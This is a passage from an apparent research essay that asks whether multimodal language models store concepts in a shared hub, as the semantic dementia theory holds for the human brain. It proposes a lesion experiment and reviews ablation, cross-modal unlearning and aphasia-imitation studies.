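These predictions aren't equally good tests. Text, images and sounds all pass through the same layers of a transformer, so crude damage to a layer will impair all three whether or not there is a hub. Rare things are harder in almost any task, so a model may lose them first after almost any damage. The second prediction is the best test, because if text and images had separate stores, we wouldn't expect damage to affect the same items in both, except those that are hard in both.

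Damage may remove specific knowledge before general knowledge only if relearning follows it. In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to produce the features of objects in a hierarchy, then deleted its hidden units a few at a time. Deletion alone damaged every level of the hierarchy at once. When they retrained the network after each deletion, it lost specific features first. They suggest that patients lose specific knowledge first because their brains keep relearning as the disease advances.

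Rogers and colleagues' 2004 network showed the order without any retraining. Jarvis and colleagues point to a difference in the output units, which were linear in their own network. A language model's softmax is nonlinear, so the model's behaviour is hard to predict from either network. If a damaged model lost "zebra" and "animal" together, that would count against a hub only if retraining didn't restore the usual order.

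### An experiment

The test needs a model that takes text, images and sounds, such as Qwen2.5-Omni. It could use a few hundred things with a recognisable look and sound, such as dogs, kettles and violins. The model would get each thing's name, picture or sound, and answer the same questions in each case. Some questions would be general (is it alive?) and some specific (does a player use a bow?). The test would count only items that the undamaged model gets right in all three modalities.

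The pictures should contain no writing, or the model could pass a picture test by reading it. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that masking the text in images changed which tasks shared important neurons with captioning.

The damage should target the attention heads and neurons that contribute to right answers about both names and pictures, because removing whole layers would be too crude. There may not be many of these shared components. *From Heads to Neurons* reports that, across four picture-related tasks, most critical neurons served only one task and few served all four. Researchers should remove the shared components from many layers at once, since other components might compensate for a loss in one place. They should also choose the components using names and pictures, then test the effects of the damage with sounds and new items. If the components belong to a general hub, the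 damage should also impair knowledge reached through sound.

To grade the damage, researchers could remove random subsets of these components, from 1% up to all of them, and make many damaged copies of the model at each level. They could then run a test that is impossible with patients. Suppose half the copies fail on a violin when given its name, and half fail when given its picture. About a quarter of the copies should fail both ways if the model stores the two kinds of knowledge separately, and nearly half should if it has a single store. Researchers would compare how often the two failures occur together in the same copy with how often they occur across two different copies with equal damage. Violins are equally hard in both cases, so difficulty can't explain any extra overlap within one copy.

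A copy of the model that had lost only the word "violin" could also fail in every modality, so at least some questions should let the model answer without naming the thing, for example by choosing a letter.

Three controls would help rule out a general breakdown. The first is to remove the same number of random components from the same layers. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* uses this kind of control and reports that multi-step reasoning depended on neurons common to text and vision models in a way that it didn't depend on random ones. The second is to test the model on tasks that don't need knowledge of things, such as comparing numbers, counting dots or judging which of two tones is higher. Random damage should lower scores on these tasks about as much as on the semantic tasks, to show that neither set is simply more fragile. The third is to check that the model still gives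 well-formed answers.

Selective damage seems possible. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing neurons important for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made errors in grammar and word form but largely kept their ability to reason.

For comparison, researchers should also damage a likely spoke. Damaging the image encoder would obviously impair picture tasks, so removing components within the language model that matter only for pictures would be more useful. In the human theory, the visual spoke stores what a lemon looks like. Damage to a true visual spoke should therefore also impair the model's answers to text questions about a lemon's colour, but not to those about the sound of a kettle.

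The result would count against a hub if researchers could damage each modality separately but could not damage all three together without causing a general breakdown. It would also count against a hub if failures in different modalities overlapped no more within one copy of the model than between copies. If names and pictures failed together but sounds survived, the model would have something more like a link between two spokes.

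### The "causal hubs" of spatial reasoning

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove part of the hidden states of ten multimodal models and call the layers where this does the most harm "causal hubs". They average a model's vectors for text and for images separately, then scale the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction *v*. While the model reads a text-only question, they replace each hidden state *h* with *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*. With α = 1, this removes the entire component of *h* along *v*.

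The main comparison uses 250 questions from each of two tasks. In one, the model reads a list of movements and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In the other, it decides whether a logical expression is true or false. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the movement task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect.

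| Model | Layers | Difference between the two tasks, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | 12–23 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | 3 and the last | 20.8 |
| Liquid | 27 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | 21–27 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 22–28 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 3 | Other tasks used |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | 8 | Other tasks used |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 6–18 | Other tasks used |

Zhang and colleagues chose the layers and how to calculate *v* separately for each model, and they say the effect sizes aren't comparable. They call the pattern a double dissociation, but one lesion tested on two tasks can show only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would need a second lesion that impaired logic and spared movement.

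The pattern also varies more than the table shows. Removing the direction made Qwen3-VL-32B about 39 points better at the movement task but nearly destroyed its ability to answer questions about coloured objects. In Emu3, removing a direction calculated from real photographs cut accuracy on the movement task from 41.6% to zero. The reported difference between this fall and the fall in logic accuracy is 13.6 points, which implies that logic fell by 28 points.

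A score of zero is odd on a task with two possible answers, because a model that had only lost track of its position should still score about 50% by guessing. Chameleon-7B began at 41% and fell to about 14%. The damaged models may have favoured the wrong answer or stopped giving valid answers, so part of the drop may not reflect a loss of spatial reasoning. Chameleon-7B's logic score didn't fall, so the damage didn't disrupt every task.

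The selective loss looks much more like damage to a spoke than to a hub. It affects one kind of content, as magnetic stimulation of the parietal lobe does in people. In most of the models, scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed, whereas semantic dementia destroys general knowledge. Mr M had almost the reverse of the models' impairment, since he could direct his wife along a country road but didn't know what sheep were. The study also gave the damaged models only text, so it can't show whether the same items fail in several modalities.

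Removing *v* is unlikely to damage a hub, because *v* is the direction that distinguishes text from images. In the invented example of happy and sad inputs, the first coordinate was 10 for text and −10 for images, and the second coded happiness in both. Removing the first coordinate would preserve the shared meaning and bring the two modalities closer together, since the happy sentence and the happy image would both have the vector (0, 1).

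The study gives good evidence that training on images can change how a model handles text. The direction from Chameleon-7B had almost no effect in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching design, where accuracy on the movement task fell by only 2 points. A visual spoke that contributes to some text tasks would fit the human theory well, but calling it a "hub" is confusing.

### Forgetting through one modality

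Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen facts, comes closer to testing whether modalities share a store. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts about 250 well-known people, places, films and other things. They used either text that named the thing or text that referred to it through a picture, then tested the models both ways. The table, calculated from their results, shows how far accuracy fell in Qwen3-VL-8B with the method that removed the most.

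| Training | Test | Fall on facts to forget | Fall on facts to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Names | 35.3 | 14.9 |
| Names | Pictures | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 37.4 | 14.7 |
| Pictures | Names | 22.2 | 12.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe the transfer of forgetting from names to pictures as incomplete. In this case there may have been no transfer, since the model lost about as much of what it was meant to keep as of what it was meant to forget. Across all eight versions of the training, scores on the facts to forget never fell more than 2.6 points further than scores on the other facts. Forgetting through pictures did carry over to names, by about 10 points more than the general loss.

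If a hub held each fact once, forgetting should carry over in both directions. But unlearning differs from a lesion because it can change how a model responds to a kind of question and leave the fact in place. Unlearning through names may therefore have damaged only the route from the name to the fact. How the model first learned the fact may also matter. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning affected both modalities about equally when it used the modality in which the model had learned the fact, and unequally otherwise. Nobody knows how Qwen3-VL learned most of what it knows about famous people.

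### Imitating patients

No study seems to have tested the full pattern of semantic dementia in a large model. Most attempts to imitate patients' symptoms concern aphasia after a stroke. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to the weights of one language layer of LLaVA 1.6 at a time and left its image encoder intact. They then tested the model on 158 pictures that it had named correctly before the damage. Damage to layers 17–29 produced most of the semantic errors, in which the model named something related to the thing in the picture. Damage to the early layers mostly left the model unable to answer. Average accuracy was 20% after damage to the first of the 40 layers and 72% after damage to the last. Damage to an early layer can do this much harm because every later layer depends on it, so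 the amount of harm doesn't show where a hub might be.

A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), compared the damaged LLaVA with 88 stroke patients on each of 175 pictures. Across the pictures, the patients' naming accuracy correlated with the damaged model's at 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the undamaged model. The correlation was highest, at 0.51, when the damage was at layer 22. Stethoscopes and microscopes were hard for both the patients and the damaged model. For semantic errors, the correlation was 0.32.

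These correlations show that people and a damaged model find many of the same pictures hard. One reason could be that the same things are rare in people's lives and in training data. Every item was a picture to name, so the results can't distinguish lost knowledge from a lost word, or show whether the model would have failed on the same things in text. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) adds a text-based sentence completion task for a damaged LLaVA, but the two tasks come from different clinical tests, so they don't cover the same items.

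Two studies of text-only models can help in choosing what kind of damage to use. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to the MLPs produced vague or formulaic language, while damage to attention produced other symptoms. The vagueness is a little like the empty speech of semantic dementia, although the researchers don't claim that their models have a clinical disorder. In *Neural Erosion* (2024), Alexos, Tsai and colleagues imitated a progressive disease by gradually removing connections or neurons from LLaMA 2, or adding noise. The model lost its mathematical abilities before its language. Patients with semantic dementia usually keep simple knowledge of numbers while they lose their knowledge of concepts, so gradually damaging a whole model doesn't reproduce their disease.
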